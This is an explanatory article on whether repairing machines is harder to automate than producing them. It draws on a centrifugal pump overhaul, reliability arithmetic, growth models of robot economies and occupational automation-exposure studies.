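# Is Repair Work Harder to Automate than Production Work?

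## Repair, production and the growth of a robot workforce

Repair means returning a failed or worn machine to working order, from finding the fault to checking the fix. Production means making new items, and in a factory most of it repeats the same steps on near-identical parts in a known position. Robots and other automatic machines have taken over many production steps during the past half century, but people still do most repairs, including repairs to the robots.

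Some researchers expect that robots will eventually build the factories that build robots, so that the number of machines doubles repeatedly without more human workers. But machines wear out, and more machines means more breakdowns. If people still had to do all the repairs, a shortage of repairers might slow this growth.

### Repairing a pump

A centrifugal pump is a very ordinary machine. A motor turns a shaft, which spins a bladed wheel, the impeller, that throws liquid outwards through a casing. Bearings hold the shaft steady, and a seal stops liquid leaking out around it. The Goulds 3196 is an industrial pump of this kind, and its *Installation, Operation, and Maintenance Manual* covers the pump's care from delivery to complete rebuild. Suppose one of the bearings is failing.

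First, someone has to notice the problem. A small electronic monitor on the pump measures vibration and temperature every five minutes and flashes a red light when either passes its limit. A person then has to find out why. A worker on a routine round might also notice the problem by hearing an odd noise or spotting a leak.

To reach the fault safely, the mechanic then has to shut the pump down, lock out the motor's power so that nobody can start it by accident, isolate the pump from its pipework, release the pressure, let everything cool and drain the liquid, which may be toxic. The mechanic then unbolts the rotating half of the pump and pulls it out of the casing while a hoist supports its weight.

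A mechanic diagnoses the fault partly before taking the pump apart and partly afterwards. Vibration can come from a worn bearing, a misaligned shaft or loose hold-down bolts. The mechanic can check the alignment and the bolts from outside, but the condition of the bearing may only become clear once the pump is apart. Goulds recommends keeping the drained oil in a clean container, because analysing it can help establish the cause of the failure.

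An old pump can be hard to take apart. If corrosion has locked the joint to the casing, the mechanic can use penetrating oil. On the smaller frames, the mechanic frees the impeller by fitting a wrench to the shaft and spinning the impeller so that the wrench handle slams into the workbench, repeating this until the impeller comes loose. If it stays stuck, Goulds instructs the mechanic to cut through the shaft and remove the impeller, seal parts and shaft end as one piece. Goulds forbids heating the impeller because trapped liquid could explode.

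The mechanic then fits new bearings (Goulds forbids reusing any that have come off the shaft), gaskets and O-rings, and inspects the remaining parts to decide which can be reused. To close up the pump, the mechanic cleans the gasket faces, sets the gap between impeller and casing, and aligns the pump with its motor. The mechanic then starts the pump, watches the pressure gauge, and checks for heat, vibration and noise. Once the pump is up to temperature, the mechanic must stop it and check the alignment again while it is still hot. The monitor also needs a reset, or it may keep comparing the rebuilt pump with an outdated baseline and raise false alarms.

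Much the same sequence appears across repair work. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, defines *repair time* (2024) as the total time spent locating the fault, diagnosing it, correcting it and checking that the machine works. O*NET, the US government database of occupations and their tasks, has a similar list for people who fix factory equipment. The core tasks in VaView's *Industrial Machinery Mechanics* include dismantling machines, examining parts for wear, diagnosing malfunctions, replacing components, reassembling the machines and running them to verify the repair. O*NET OnLine's *Examine parts for defects, such as breakage or excessive wear* includes workers as different as wind turbine technicians and watch repairers, each with their own inspecting, fixing and testing tasks.

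### Building a pump

Grundfos, a Danish manufacturer, makes a different pump, the circulator that pushes water around a building's heating system. Putting moving parts into a casing is a comparable job, however, and one of the company's engineers has described how Grundfos automated it. *Robotic assembly* (Edmondson, 2005) reports that a single highly automated line, with only a few manual stations left, produced over 800 variants of the circulator. Camera-guided feeders presented the parts that differed between variants, and robots and programmable machines inserted them. Each part had standard places for gripping, so the line did not need a different gripper for every variant.

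A line like this takes a lot of preparation. Parts vary slightly in size, and robots and fixtures vary slightly in position, so engineers have to "run in" each new variant by testing the program against the full spread of parts. Edmondson reported that this spread could take months to appear when a product was made in small volumes. The Grundfos team considered vision systems and force sensing to handle the variation, but found that these added cost, programming effort and time per pump. They chose a simple mechanical device with some give in it. After a six-month production trial, they concluded that enlarging the chamfers, the bevelled edges that guide one part into another, would make the sideways give unnecessary.

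They changed the pump to suit the robot. This is normal in production, where the same company often controls the part, the fixture and the robot, and can spread the cost of the change over a very large number of units. Grundfos makes more than 16 million pumps a year, according to *Servo Hydraulic Press Saves Energy* (Howard, 2025). A mechanic repairing a corroded 3196 has to work with the pump as it is.

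Repair and production overlap in assembly. Reassembling a repaired pump is like assembling a new one, since many of the same parts go together in the same order. But noticing the fault, getting to it, explaining it and taking a worn machine apart have no close counterpart on the assembly line. Most arguments about the difficulty of repair start with these stages.

### Inspection, maintenance, diagnosis and repair

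Automation has advanced much further in some parts of a mechanic's work than in others, so "maintenance", which people often use for all of it, is too broad a term here.

Preventive maintenance is servicing done before a failure. Its purpose is to slow degradation and make failure less likely (Electropedia, *preventive maintenance*, 2024). On the Goulds 3196, it includes an oil change every 2,000 operating hours or every three months. Some of this work is easy to eliminate through design. Goulds also describes bearings that their maker greases and seals for life, so the owner doesn't have to lubricate them.

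Inspection means checking a machine's condition without explaining what is wrong or changing anything. The 3196's monitor automates part of this work, but a person still checks the oil through the sight glass and looks for leaks in the pipes.

Diagnosis means working out, by observation and tests, which fault explains the symptoms. The standard vocabulary distinguishes this from finding the broken part. Electropedia (2015) uses *fault localization* for identifying the faulty sub-item at the level of detail the maintenance requires. A technician who plans to swap the entire rotating half of the pump only needs to know that the fault lies somewhere inside it. To replace a single bearing, the technician needs to know which one is faulty and ideally why it failed, because the new one may otherwise fail the same way. The training notes in TTE's *Fault Diagnosis Techniques* therefore tell technicians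 to remove the root cause before they adjust or replace anything.

Physical repair is the hands-on work of opening a machine, replacing or restoring parts, and closing it again. Even within this hands-on work, EC&M's *Defining a Repair* (2020) lists meanings of "repair" that range from getting a machine running in time for a deadline to restoring it to the manufacturer's original condition. A robot that can do a quick fix may therefore not be able to do an overhaul.

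A program that identifies likely faults from vibration data automates some inspection and diagnosis, but not the physical work of repair, such as loosening bolts.

### How often machines fail and how long they stay down

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the expected operating time from one failure to the next. Electropedia's *mean operating time between failures* (2015) uses the term only for repairable items. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time that a repair takes, but the same abbreviation also stands for mean time to restoration, the preferred meaning in Electropedia's *mean time to restoration* (2015). Repair time excludes delays such as the wait for a spare part, while time to restoration includes them because it runs until the machine is working again.

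Availability is the share of time for which a machine is able to work. In the simple long-run case:

availability = mean up time ÷ (mean up time + mean down time)

A hypothetical pump runs around the clock and fails once every 4,000 operating hours on average. The mechanic needs 8 hours to fix it, and waiting for the mechanic and the parts adds another 32. Each failure therefore stops the pump for 40 hours, and availability is 4,000 ÷ 4,040, or about 99.0%. A mechanic who worked twice as fast would raise availability only to 99.1%, while eliminating the wait would raise it to 99.8%.

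Availability does not measure how much of the repair work people do. This pump fails about 2.2 times a year, so it needs roughly 17 hours of a mechanic's time annually. If robots took over part of the job, the hours left for people would be its *human repair hours per machine-year*. Without robots, a million such pumps would need nearly 8,700 mechanics, each working 2,000 hours a year. Two million pumps would need twice as many, unless the pumps became more reliable or the repairs quicker.

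### Robots that build robot factories

Factories can make robots, and robots can build and staff factories. If robots could do every job in this loop, including the mining, smelting and construction it depends on, the loop could produce more factories and more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how such growth might unfold. The machines in a whole set of factories would make parts for one another and together reproduce the entire set, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Today the supply of workers limits this kind of expansion, because a new factory needs people to run it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that machine labour would remove this limit, since an economy could then manufacture its workers along with everything else.

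The speed of such growth depends on how fast machines get built and how fast they disappear. The *net replication rate* is the difference between the two:

net replication rate = new machines per machine-year − machines lost per machine-year

Suppose every 100 machines build 50 more in a year, while wear and failure remove 10. The net growth rate is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per year. If growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by this rate, or about 1.7 years. These numbers are illustrative; published estimates of the doubling time for a fully automated economy tend to be around a year or two.

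Repair affects both losses and construction. If there are too few repairers and owners scrap machines they would otherwise have fixed, losses rise. With losses of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the net rate falls to 0.2 and the doubling time rises to about 3.5 years. If broken machines wait for repair instead, construction slows. With a fifth of the stock idle at any moment, the 100 machines build 40 new ones a year instead of 50, and the doubling time is 2.3 years even though no extra machines are lost. If losses rise enough to equal construction, the stock stops growing.

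Whether a broken machine counts as lost can also change. Electropedia's *repairable item* (2015) notes that an item may be repairable under some conditions and not others, and that these conditions can be economic. If new pumps became cheap and mechanics scarce, an owner might sensibly throw away a pump that would be worth repairing today.

Growth estimates allow for wear, but they tend to assume the repair work will get done. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) subtracts the replacement of worn-out equipment and, in most of its scenarios, includes downtime for maintenance. It also assumes that robots do the maintenance faster than human crews would. That is reasonable in a calculation about full automation, but it leaves open whether robots could do the work.

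### Two questions, and three meanings of "harder"

Whether repair is harder to automate than production is a separate question from whether that difficulty would limit how fast a stock of robots could grow. Repair might be very hard to automate and still not slow growth much, if machines seldom failed or if people who had left other jobs could do the repairs. Binder makes a similar but more general argument that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

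"Harder" is also ambiguous. It can mean technically harder, so that robots cannot do the job reliably at any price. It can mean more expensive per job, so that a robot could do the work but the equipment, programming and setup would cost more than they save. Or it can mean automated later, for whatever reason.

In Grundfos' *The good factory has robots* (2006), the development engineer Gert Madsen said that the company's robots could do practically anything once its technology centre had developed them further. But he also said that Grundfos had reached saturation with 124 robots, because robots belonged on large batches and few such tasks were left. By his account, then, even in production rather than repair, the remaining work was within a robot's abilities but not worth automating.

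The distinction also matters for growth. If robots cannot do some repairs, the supply of human repair hours could eventually cap the number of working machines. If robots can do every repair but some are expensive, repair uses up output that could have gone into new machines, so growth is slower, but the number of people does not cap it. If repair is automated later than production, the delay matters only if the robot stock starts growing rapidly before repair is automated.

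## Arguments that repair is harder to automate, and the replies

People who argue that repair is harder to automate usually give five reasons. Any one repair job is rare, the machine's condition is unknown, other equipment blocks the way to the fault, the fault is often out of sight, and developers have few examples of rare failures to train a robot on. Rarity mostly makes automation expensive, but a seized bolt or a part beyond reach can stop a robot even after someone has bought it.

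### Few repeats of any one job

Before a robot can do a task, somebody has to pay for the gripper, the fixture, the program and the testing. That cost is much the same whether the robot then does the task ten times or a million times, so automation pays only above a certain number of repeats:

repeats to break even = cost of automating the task ÷ saving per repeat

Suppose that automating one variant of a task costs $100,000. A production-line robot that saves $2 per cycle recovers that cost after 50,000 cycles, or 50 working days on a line making 1,000 units a day. A robot that saves $200 each time it frees a corroded impeller on one size of pump recovers the cost after only 500 repairs, but that takes 25 years if the job arises 20 times a year.

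Even that overstates the case for the repair robot, because it ignores interest. At 5% interest, saving $4,000 a year forever is worth $80,000 today, so the owner would never get the $100,000 back.

In this example the robot can technically do both jobs, and repair is harder only in that it costs more per job. Mathieu Bélanger-Barrette, an engineer at the gripper maker Robotiq, uses "hard" in the same sense in Robohub's *Evaluating what’s easy and what’s hard to automate in your workshop* (2015). He classes identical parts in fixed positions as easy to automate, and varied parts, moving parts and work that needs force feedback as hard, though he says the hard tasks are possible with more effort.

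One reply is that the number of repeats depends on how many plants share the program. If 100 plants with the same model of pump shared it, the job would arise 2,000 times a year and the program would pay for itself in three months. Developers already look for repair and dismantling work that repeats. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (2026) notes that robotic disassembly cells often target electric-vehicle batteries, which are valuable and whose structure divides the job into clear stages.

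A more damaging reply is that robots may stop needing separate engineering for each task, because a single trained model, called a general-purpose controller, could run a robot through many different tasks. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a controller that covers 5,000 repair variants, each arising 20 times a year and saving $200 each time. The controller would save $20 million a year and pay for itself in five years, ignoring interest. Engineering the variants one at a time would cost $500 million for the same saving. With such a controller, the rarity of each variant no longer matters, as long as there is enough repair work in total.

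Two commenters on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI, argued about such a controller in early 2024, in a thread called *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*. One described a model that learns from recordings of people and robots at work and then practises in simulation. This commenter expected a model that had practised oiling and inserting 100 kinds of bolt to cope with a new bolt whose properties fell within that range. The other, whom the first addresses as Donald Hobson, doubted that this would save much skilled labour.

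The bolt example also shows where the reply might fail. Although an unfamiliar size of bolt lies between familiar sizes, a bolt with its head sheared off may fall outside the range of anything the robot has practised. The optimist also expected many rare jobs to stay unautomated.

Some costs also recur with every repair job, no matter how general the robot's controller is. Someone has to get the robot to the broken machine, and a robot kept only for repairs stands idle between jobs, while a production robot can work all day. A robot that did other work between repairs would largely avoid the cost of idle time.

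### Unknown condition

On an assembly line, engineers know roughly what the next part will be like. A machine that has run for ten years may have corroded joints, seized or missing fasteners, and an improvised repair that nobody wrote down. A robot following a plan based on the original drawings will then try a step that is no longer possible, and may break the machine.

Most of the support for this argument comes from research on taking apart discarded products. *Redefining End-of-Life* (2026), a review of automation for remanufacturing electronics, describes disassembly as the most complex stage and the critical bottleneck to automation, because products vary between models and nobody can predict how their owners have used them. *Industrial-Grade Robust Robot Vision for Screw Detection and Removal under Uneven Conditions* (2026) reports that corrosion, bent parts and dirt make fasteners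 harder to see and handle. It also cites time studies of manual disassembly in which finding and removing fasteners took the most time. If that holds for repair, the uncertainty is concentrated in the step that uses the most labour.

Discarded appliances are probably in worse condition than a maintained pump whose manual is available, so these papers may overstate the problem for factories. They may also understate it, because a recycler can break parts that a repairer would have to keep intact.

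The reply is that a robot can plan even when a machine's condition is uncertain. *From CAD to POMDP* (Baumgärtner, Hansjosten et al., 2025) describes an electric motor whose rotor can come out through either of two lids. The larger lid has fewer screws, so a planner that relies only on the drawings always chooses it. But if those screws have probably rusted solid, going through the smaller lid may be quicker.

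Suppose, for illustration, that the larger lid takes 60 seconds to remove and the smaller one 90, and that seized screws on the larger lid would add 240 seconds of milling. If the chance of seizure is p, the larger lid takes 60 + 240p seconds on average, so it is the better choice only when p is below one in eight.

Baumgärtner and colleagues generalise this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. The model assigns each pair of parts a probability that one can move relative to the other in a given direction. These probabilities start as ones and zeros taken from the design drawings, but if it is unclear whether two parts have stuck together, the planner can use 0.5 instead of 1. Corrosion or old glue can reduce the value to zero in every direction, while wear can allow movement in directions that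 the drawings rule out. The robot updates the probabilities as it works. For example, if it pulls at a part and the gripper slips, the part is probably stuck.

When nothing else works, the planner can use milling or cutting, with a penalty that reflects the value of the part destroyed. In simulation, this approach had a shorter average disassembly time than fixed plans and handled missing or stuck parts.

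So uncertainty about a machine's condition doesn't by itself prevent automation. But the implemented system accounted for only one kind of deterioration, stuck parts, and relied on an earlier inspection for its starting probabilities. Structural damage can change the relations between parts in arbitrary ways, and a bracket welded on after the machine was built isn't in the drawings. Repair also allows fewer destructive shortcuts than dismantling, because the mechanic has to replace whatever gets cut and the machine has to run again.

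A better general-purpose controller would help, because a robot that had handled thousands of rusty screws would make better guesses about the next one. But it would still have to sense whether that screw was turning or about to shear. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* makes a similar point about releasing snap-fits and unplugging connectors, which depend on how the part responds to force.

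### Access

Assembly workers fit the inner parts of a machine before the outer parts cover them. A repairer starts with the finished machine, often with pipes, cables and other machines installed around it later. A part that would be easy to remove on a workbench may be out of reach where the machine stands.

Baumgärtner and colleagues built a planner that treats whether a robot can reach a part as a separate problem from whether the part is free to move. It checks whether the tool can reach the part, then whether the robot can, and only then plans the full movement. A repair that one robot can do may therefore be impossible for another.

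Hobson used this point against the general-purpose controller. The optimist wanted to train it on actions described in a form that didn't depend on the robot's body. Hobson replied that the right approach sometimes depends heavily on the body. A strong arm can lift a heavy object that a weaker one would need levers and winches to move, and some arms fit into a cramped space while others must first take out the parts in the way.

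The optimist suggested that a robot could download a machine's assembly plan and follow it in reverse. That might work for the machine itself, but the plan won't include anything added later, such as pipework that the owner's contractor put in front of the access panel.

Access is mostly a problem of geometry, though, and some of it can be solved. Engineers can build slimmer arms and longer tools, and robots don't need protection from the fumes that keep a mechanic out. When robots build new factories, the designers can leave room for repair robots. Access is therefore a strong argument about existing machines, but a weaker one about machines that robots might build later.

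### A hidden fault

A repairer often has to work out what the task is, while a robot on an assembly line usually doesn't. Hobson gave the example of coffee spilt into a laptop. Which parts need replacing depends on where the coffee ran, and nobody can predict that, so someone has to look for damage and test the parts.

The optimist answered that testing parts is a simple procedure of swapping the suspect part for a good one and seeing whether the fault goes away. This works well when the fault is inside a replaceable part and appears every time someone checks for it.

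Car mechanics meet faults that do neither. *The perils of automotive diagnostics and repair* (2018), from the trade magazine FenderBender, describes a car that began misfiring on one cylinder after the owner's cousin had changed a gasket. The fuel injector on that cylinder sounded wrong through a stethoscope, so the mechanics replaced it with one they knew worked. The misfire continued, and they had to start checking the injector's wiring. In FenderBender's *How I developed critical thinking skills to solve diagnostic dilemmas*, a car was repeatedly towed to the shop, where it started perfectly. The technicians made no progress until it failed to start in front of one of them. A few quick checks then narrowed the search considerably.

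Intermittent faults make repairs hard to verify. Suppose a car fails to start one time in 20. A technician swaps a part, and the car then starts ten times in a row. If the swap did nothing, that would still happen about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). To bring that chance below 5%, the technician would need 59 successful starts in a row.

But a human technician faces the same odds. The difficulty comes from missing information, and a machine that logged its own sensor readings all day might record the one bad start that the technician never sees. Hidden faults make repair harder than production, but it doesn't follow that people will stay better than software at finding them. Answering that question requires testing AI on real diagnostic problems.

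### Little data on rare failures

If robots learn from examples, rare events are a problem because they provide few of them. A production line making 1,000 units a day, 250 days a year, gives a robot's developers 250,000 examples of the same operation each year. The hypothetical pump in the introduction fails about 2.2 times a year, so a company with 1,000 of them sees about 2,200 failures a year. A fault that causes one in a thousand of those failures would occur about twice a year.

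Simulation is the obvious way to make up the shortage. The LessWrong optimist relied heavily on it, especially on neural simulators, which learn to predict what a robot's cameras will see next. After Hobson raised the spilt coffee example, the optimist conceded that a neural simulator probably wouldn't cover repair, but argued that the robot could at least notice when it faced a problem it couldn't handle. If it expected a working laptop and saw a blank screen, it could call a specialist, as most people would. This is sensible, but it leaves unusual repairs to humans.

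Pooling data is a better answer. A million of these pumps would have about 2.2 million failures a year, and the one-in-a-thousand fault would occur some 2,200 times. As the number of robots grew into the millions, their developers would see more cases of every robot fault, provided the robots were alike and their owners shared the records. Rarity is therefore a bigger obstacle early in that growth than later. But each new design would bring some new faults, and the slow ones, such as fatigue cracks, would take years to appear.

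If general-purpose controllers work, they would weaken one of the five arguments most, the argument that repair jobs seldom repeat. They would also reduce the shortage of data, though more slowly. Unknown condition and poor access would remain problems because they concern the machine being repaired rather than the cost of programming the robot. Hidden faults would also remain a problem for both people and software.

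### Routine work and Moravec's paradox

Two older ideas lie behind much of this debate, and they make different predictions about repair.

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane define a task as routine if machines can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and as nonroutine if people don't understand its rules well enough to write them as code. They also separate manual work from information work, which gives four categories. They expected computers to replace a great deal of labour in routine manual work, such as repetitive assembly, but to do little to replace or assist workers in nonroutine manual work, such as driving a truck or cleaning buildings. They expected computers to assist people doing nonroutine information work, such as diagnosing patients or testing hypotheses.

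The paper does not use repair as an example in any of its four categories. Its closest reference is a quotation from the management writer Peter Drucker, who predicted in 1954 that new technology would require many highly trained people to design, produce and maintain the tools. Under the paper's definitions, finding a fault would presumably be nonroutine analytic work, much like medical diagnosis, and fixing a worn machine would be nonroutine manual work. This implies that production would be automated before repair, and that mechanics would keep their hands-on work while computers helped them with diagnosis without replacing them.

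The paper has some evidence for the routine half of its theory. When two industries differed by 10 percentage points in their share of routine work in 1960, the more routine one ranked about 19 percentage points higher in computer adoption by 1997. But this evidence concerns people using computers at work, not robots, and we can learn little about repair from it. The paper uses a finger dexterity score to measure routine manual work, and mechanics need dexterity too, so the score wouldn't separate them cleanly from assemblers.

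The boundary has also moved since 2003, when Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic as an example of a nonroutine task. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a speaker says the robotaxi company Waymo basically has working self-driving technology, though it is still years from replacing most taxi drivers. Developers trained self-driving systems on examples instead of writing down all the rules of driving, and a general-purpose controller would learn to repair things the same way. Autor and colleagues used "nonroutine" for tasks that programmers could not specify at the time, and they qualified their description with "at present".

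In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and not intrinsically very difficult.

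Applied to repair, it predicts that software will learn to reason about faults well before robots can handle corroded bolts. For diagnosis, this is nearly the opposite of what the 2003 categories imply, but both ideas predict that the hands-on work will be hard to automate.

Moravec's paradox doesn't explain why production should be easier to automate than repair, since fitting a bearing into a pump also takes perception and movement. Autor and colleagues supply the missing step in a footnote, where they credit Herbert Simon with the idea that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Grundfos' pump parts, for example, have standard gripping places. A factory can prepare for production in this way much more easily than for breakdowns.

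The paradox's value as a forecast is also debatable. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and doesn't predict which ones will turn out to be hard.

### Which half of repair is hard?

The LessWrong argument was sharpest over computer chip factories. While estimating how fast robots could multiply, the optimist said these factories were already fully automated, with people there only for maintenance and for improving the process. Hobson replied that if people still did the maintenance, all the robots would end up broken and idle for lack of human repairers.

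The optimist answered that a repairer's reasoning amounts to a simple algorithm, citing videos of someone repairing a Tesla and some first-hand experience of fixing modern devices. Each module reports its own status, and a map shows which modules depend on which. The repairer runs the simple tests in the manual and replaces the suspected module. If the problem persists, the next one to suspect is the module that reported the fault, or one connected to it. For a computer with a glitchy screen, the repairer tries a new cable, then a different monitor, then another graphics card, then a memory test. If none of these finds the fault, the motherboard and the processor remain.

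The optimist thought the hard part was the robotics, such as touching a multimeter to two points, sanding off corrosion, checking the oil for metal shavings, or reaching an awkward screw. Tasks like these had been the bottleneck for 60 years. Even so, the optimist found it odd to imagine an AI that could design a bridge but couldn't replace a rusty bolt under it.

Neither commenter offered measurements. Hobson's view has a little anecdotal support in the Asterisk discussion, where a speaker considers why a certain robot company had not spread everywhere after six years. The speaker wasn't sure, but suspected some combination of thin profit margins, the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, and the human labour needed to maintain them. This suggests that maintenance can slow a robot business down, but it doesn't show whether the thinking or the handling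 was the obstacle.

Diagnosis is also harder to separate from physical work than the optimist suggests, since it includes tasks such as checking the oil for shavings and listening to a fuel injector through a stethoscope. Hobson's own example was a computer-controlled machine tool with a part snapped off and jammed in its workings. The repairer has to reach in to find out what has happened, and what they find determines what they do next. Even if software could reason perfectly about symptoms, a person or machine would still have to collect them.

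Still, whether handling or diagnosis is the harder half of repair affects how serious a shortage of repairers would be. If handling is harder, software could tell a person with modest training which bolt to undo, and many people could learn to do that. If diagnosis is harder, experts would be scarce, but one expert could advise dozens of sites in a day without travelling. The shortage would be worst if the two halves couldn't be separated, because each broken machine would need an expert on site.

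## Studies that score occupations and tasks for automation

The arguments so far do not show how much harder repair is to automate than production. Economists and computer scientists have tried to measure how open every occupation is to automation. They list the tasks in each occupation, have people or software judge which ones a technology could do, and combine the judgements into a single score. Economists often call this score task exposure. It measures how far a technology could do or speed up the occupation's tasks, and does not forecast job losses.

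An occupation's automation score depends on which technology the raters considered. Mechanics may score low because their work is hard to automate, or because the raters were asked about chatbots, which cannot do physical work.

### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) is an early and much-cited source of automation scores. Experts labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable (1) or not (0). Frey and Osborne trained a statistical model to predict these labels from features of each job, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was "computerisable", a term that covered robots as well as software.

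In their slides on *Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne gave finger dexterity and persuasion as examples of the study's job features. They expected perception, manipulation, creativity and social intelligence to be bottlenecks to automation. They also thought unstructured surroundings would delay automation, so robots would work in warehouses and airports long before homes and offices. On this reasoning, repair jobs should score lower for automation risk than factory jobs.

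Repair occupations generally score lower than assembly occupations. The midpoint for the 50 or so occupations in the US classification's installation, maintenance and repair group is about 0.7, compared with 0.93 for the nine kinds of assembler. Industrial machinery mechanics, who would fix the pump in the introduction, score 0.67, while team assemblers score 0.97.

Within the repair group, however, the scores vary widely and are hard to explain. Power-line repairers score 0.097 and watch repairers 0.99. Medical equipment repairers score 0.27 and camera repairers 0.97, though both open small, intricate devices and look for a fault. Car mechanics score 0.59, motorcycle mechanics 0.79 and bicycle repairers 0.94. Machinery maintenance workers score 0.86, well above the mechanics who deal with breakdowns, which makes sense because maintenance workers mostly do routine servicing.

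The 70 labelled occupations included no repair jobs. The experts labelled all three production jobs in the set automatable (electronic equipment assemblers, sewing machine operators and operators of computer-controlled machine tools). The closest jobs to repair were perhaps plumbing, which they labelled not automatable, and sheet metal work, which they labelled automatable. Since no expert had judged whether a mechanic's job could be automated, the model inferred the answer from the features that mechanics share with people in other jobs.

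Frey and Osborne tested the labels by splitting the 70 occupations in half at random 100 times, and found that one half predicted the other with high accuracy. This suggests the labels were consistent with one another, but it can't show whether the model was right about repair, because there was no repair label to predict.

The results also depend on how a study treats manual skill. Frey and Osborne treated the need for manipulation as an obstacle to automation, whereas Autor, Levy and Murnane had used finger dexterity as a sign of routine work. A mechanic's dexterity therefore makes the job look harder to automate in the first study and easier in the second.

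A score of 0.67 for mechanics means that the model assigned a 67% probability to the whole occupation being automatable. It is easy to misread as the share of a mechanic's tasks that machines could do.

### From robots to language models

Ten years later, researchers were more interested in large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked whether access to an LLM could at least halve the time a person needs for a task without making the result worse. They applied this test to O*NET, which at the time listed 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader work activities.

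The researchers gave each task one of three main labels. "Direct exposure" meant that a chatbot alone could halve the time the task takes. The second label meant that someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and the third meant no exposure. They then calculated three scores for each occupation: the share of its tasks with direct exposure, that share plus half the share needing extra software, and the sum of both shares.

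A hypothetical mechanic has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot could halve the time spent writing up completed jobs. With extra software, it could also halve the time spent searching the manuals and the time spent ordering parts. The other seven tasks involve handling the machine. The mechanic scores 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on how much weight the two tasks that need extra software get. For the seven hands-on tasks, the scores show only that a language model wouldn't speed them up much.

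Most of the human raters had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, but the researchers themselves labelled the activities that clearly needed physical effort or dexterity, which would include most hands-on repair. They acknowledged that their raters did not come from a wide range of occupations and might misjudge unfamiliar work. GPT-4 separately rated every task, and its labels matched the human ones 66% to 82% of the time, depending on which of the three scores was compared.

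Eloundou and colleagues found that manufacturing was among the industries less exposed to language models. They also compared their scores with older measures and found that jobs rated as more exposed to robots tended to be less exposed to language models. This makes sense because language models do no physical work themselves, but it also means that a low score is no evidence that a job would be hard for a robot.

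### Scores from chatbot conversations

Eloundou and colleagues relied on judgements about what a model could do, whereas *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) examined what people were using one for. The researchers, all at Microsoft, took about 100,000 US conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024, and a similar number that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They used GPT-4o to match each conversation to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are broad enough to apply across many occupations.

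An activity counts towards an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of chatbot use. If it does, its contribution is:

contribution = weight of the activity in the job × share of conversations that completed the task × share in which the chatbot could help with a moderate or larger part of the activity

Suppose an activity makes up 20% of a job, the chatbot completes the task in 90% of the relevant conversations, and it could help with a substantial part of the activity in 40% of them. The activity then adds 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.072 to the occupation's score, which is the sum over all its activities.

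The researchers did this twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the chatbot did, and averaged the results. They removed tasks that involve touching or moving things from the chatbot's actions but not from the user's goals. A question about how to fix a leaking pump would therefore count as evidence that AI applies to repair, even though the person asking still has to fix it.

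### Scores from a survey of workers

*Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), from the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), started with a survey of 1,640 workers in Poland. Each worker rated tasks from their own broad group of occupations on a scale from 0 ("no automation potential using GenAI") to 100. The survey produced 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks.

Experts reviewed a large sample of the ratings and discussed the ones they disagreed about. The researchers then gave the adjusted ratings to an AI model, which predicted scores for the remaining tasks and for the tasks in the international classification of occupations. A mechanic's published score is therefore an AI prediction based on human ratings from a broad occupational group that also includes bricklayers and printers.

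Gmyrek and colleagues asked about generative AI and deliberately left out other kinds of AI, including the image recognition that factories use in production.

### Matched pairs of jobs

The table compares repair jobs with production jobs that involve similar objects. The three studies use different scales, so scores can be compared within a row but not between studies. Tomlinson and colleagues' published tables do not list industrial machinery mechanics separately, so that row compares the groups that include mechanics and assemblers.

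| Study | Repair job | Score | Production job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Industrial machinery mechanics | 0.67 | Team assemblers | 0.97 |
| Frey and Osborne | Industrial machinery mechanics | 0.67 | Engine and other machine assemblers | 0.82 |
| Frey and Osborne | Tire repairers and changers | 0.70 | Tire builders | 0.94 |
| Frey and Osborne | Aircraft mechanics | 0.71 | Aircraft structure assemblers | 0.79 |
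| Frey and Osborne | Watch repairers | 0.99 | Timing device assemblers | 0.98 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Other maintenance workers (group) | 0.10 | Assemblers and fabricators (group) | 0.11 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Tire repairers and changers | 0.023 | Tire builders | 0.012 |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | Agricultural and industrial machinery mechanics | 0.17 | Mechanical machinery assemblers | 0.27 |
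| Gmyrek and colleagues | Electronics mechanics and servicers | 0.25 | Electrical and electronic equipment assemblers | 0.28 |

Frey and Osborne score production work as more automatable than repair work in every pair except watches. In the Copilot scores, the order varies by pair. Tire repairers score almost twice as high as tire builders, but both scores are so close to zero that the ratio means little. The two occupations are only 14 places apart in a ranking of 785.

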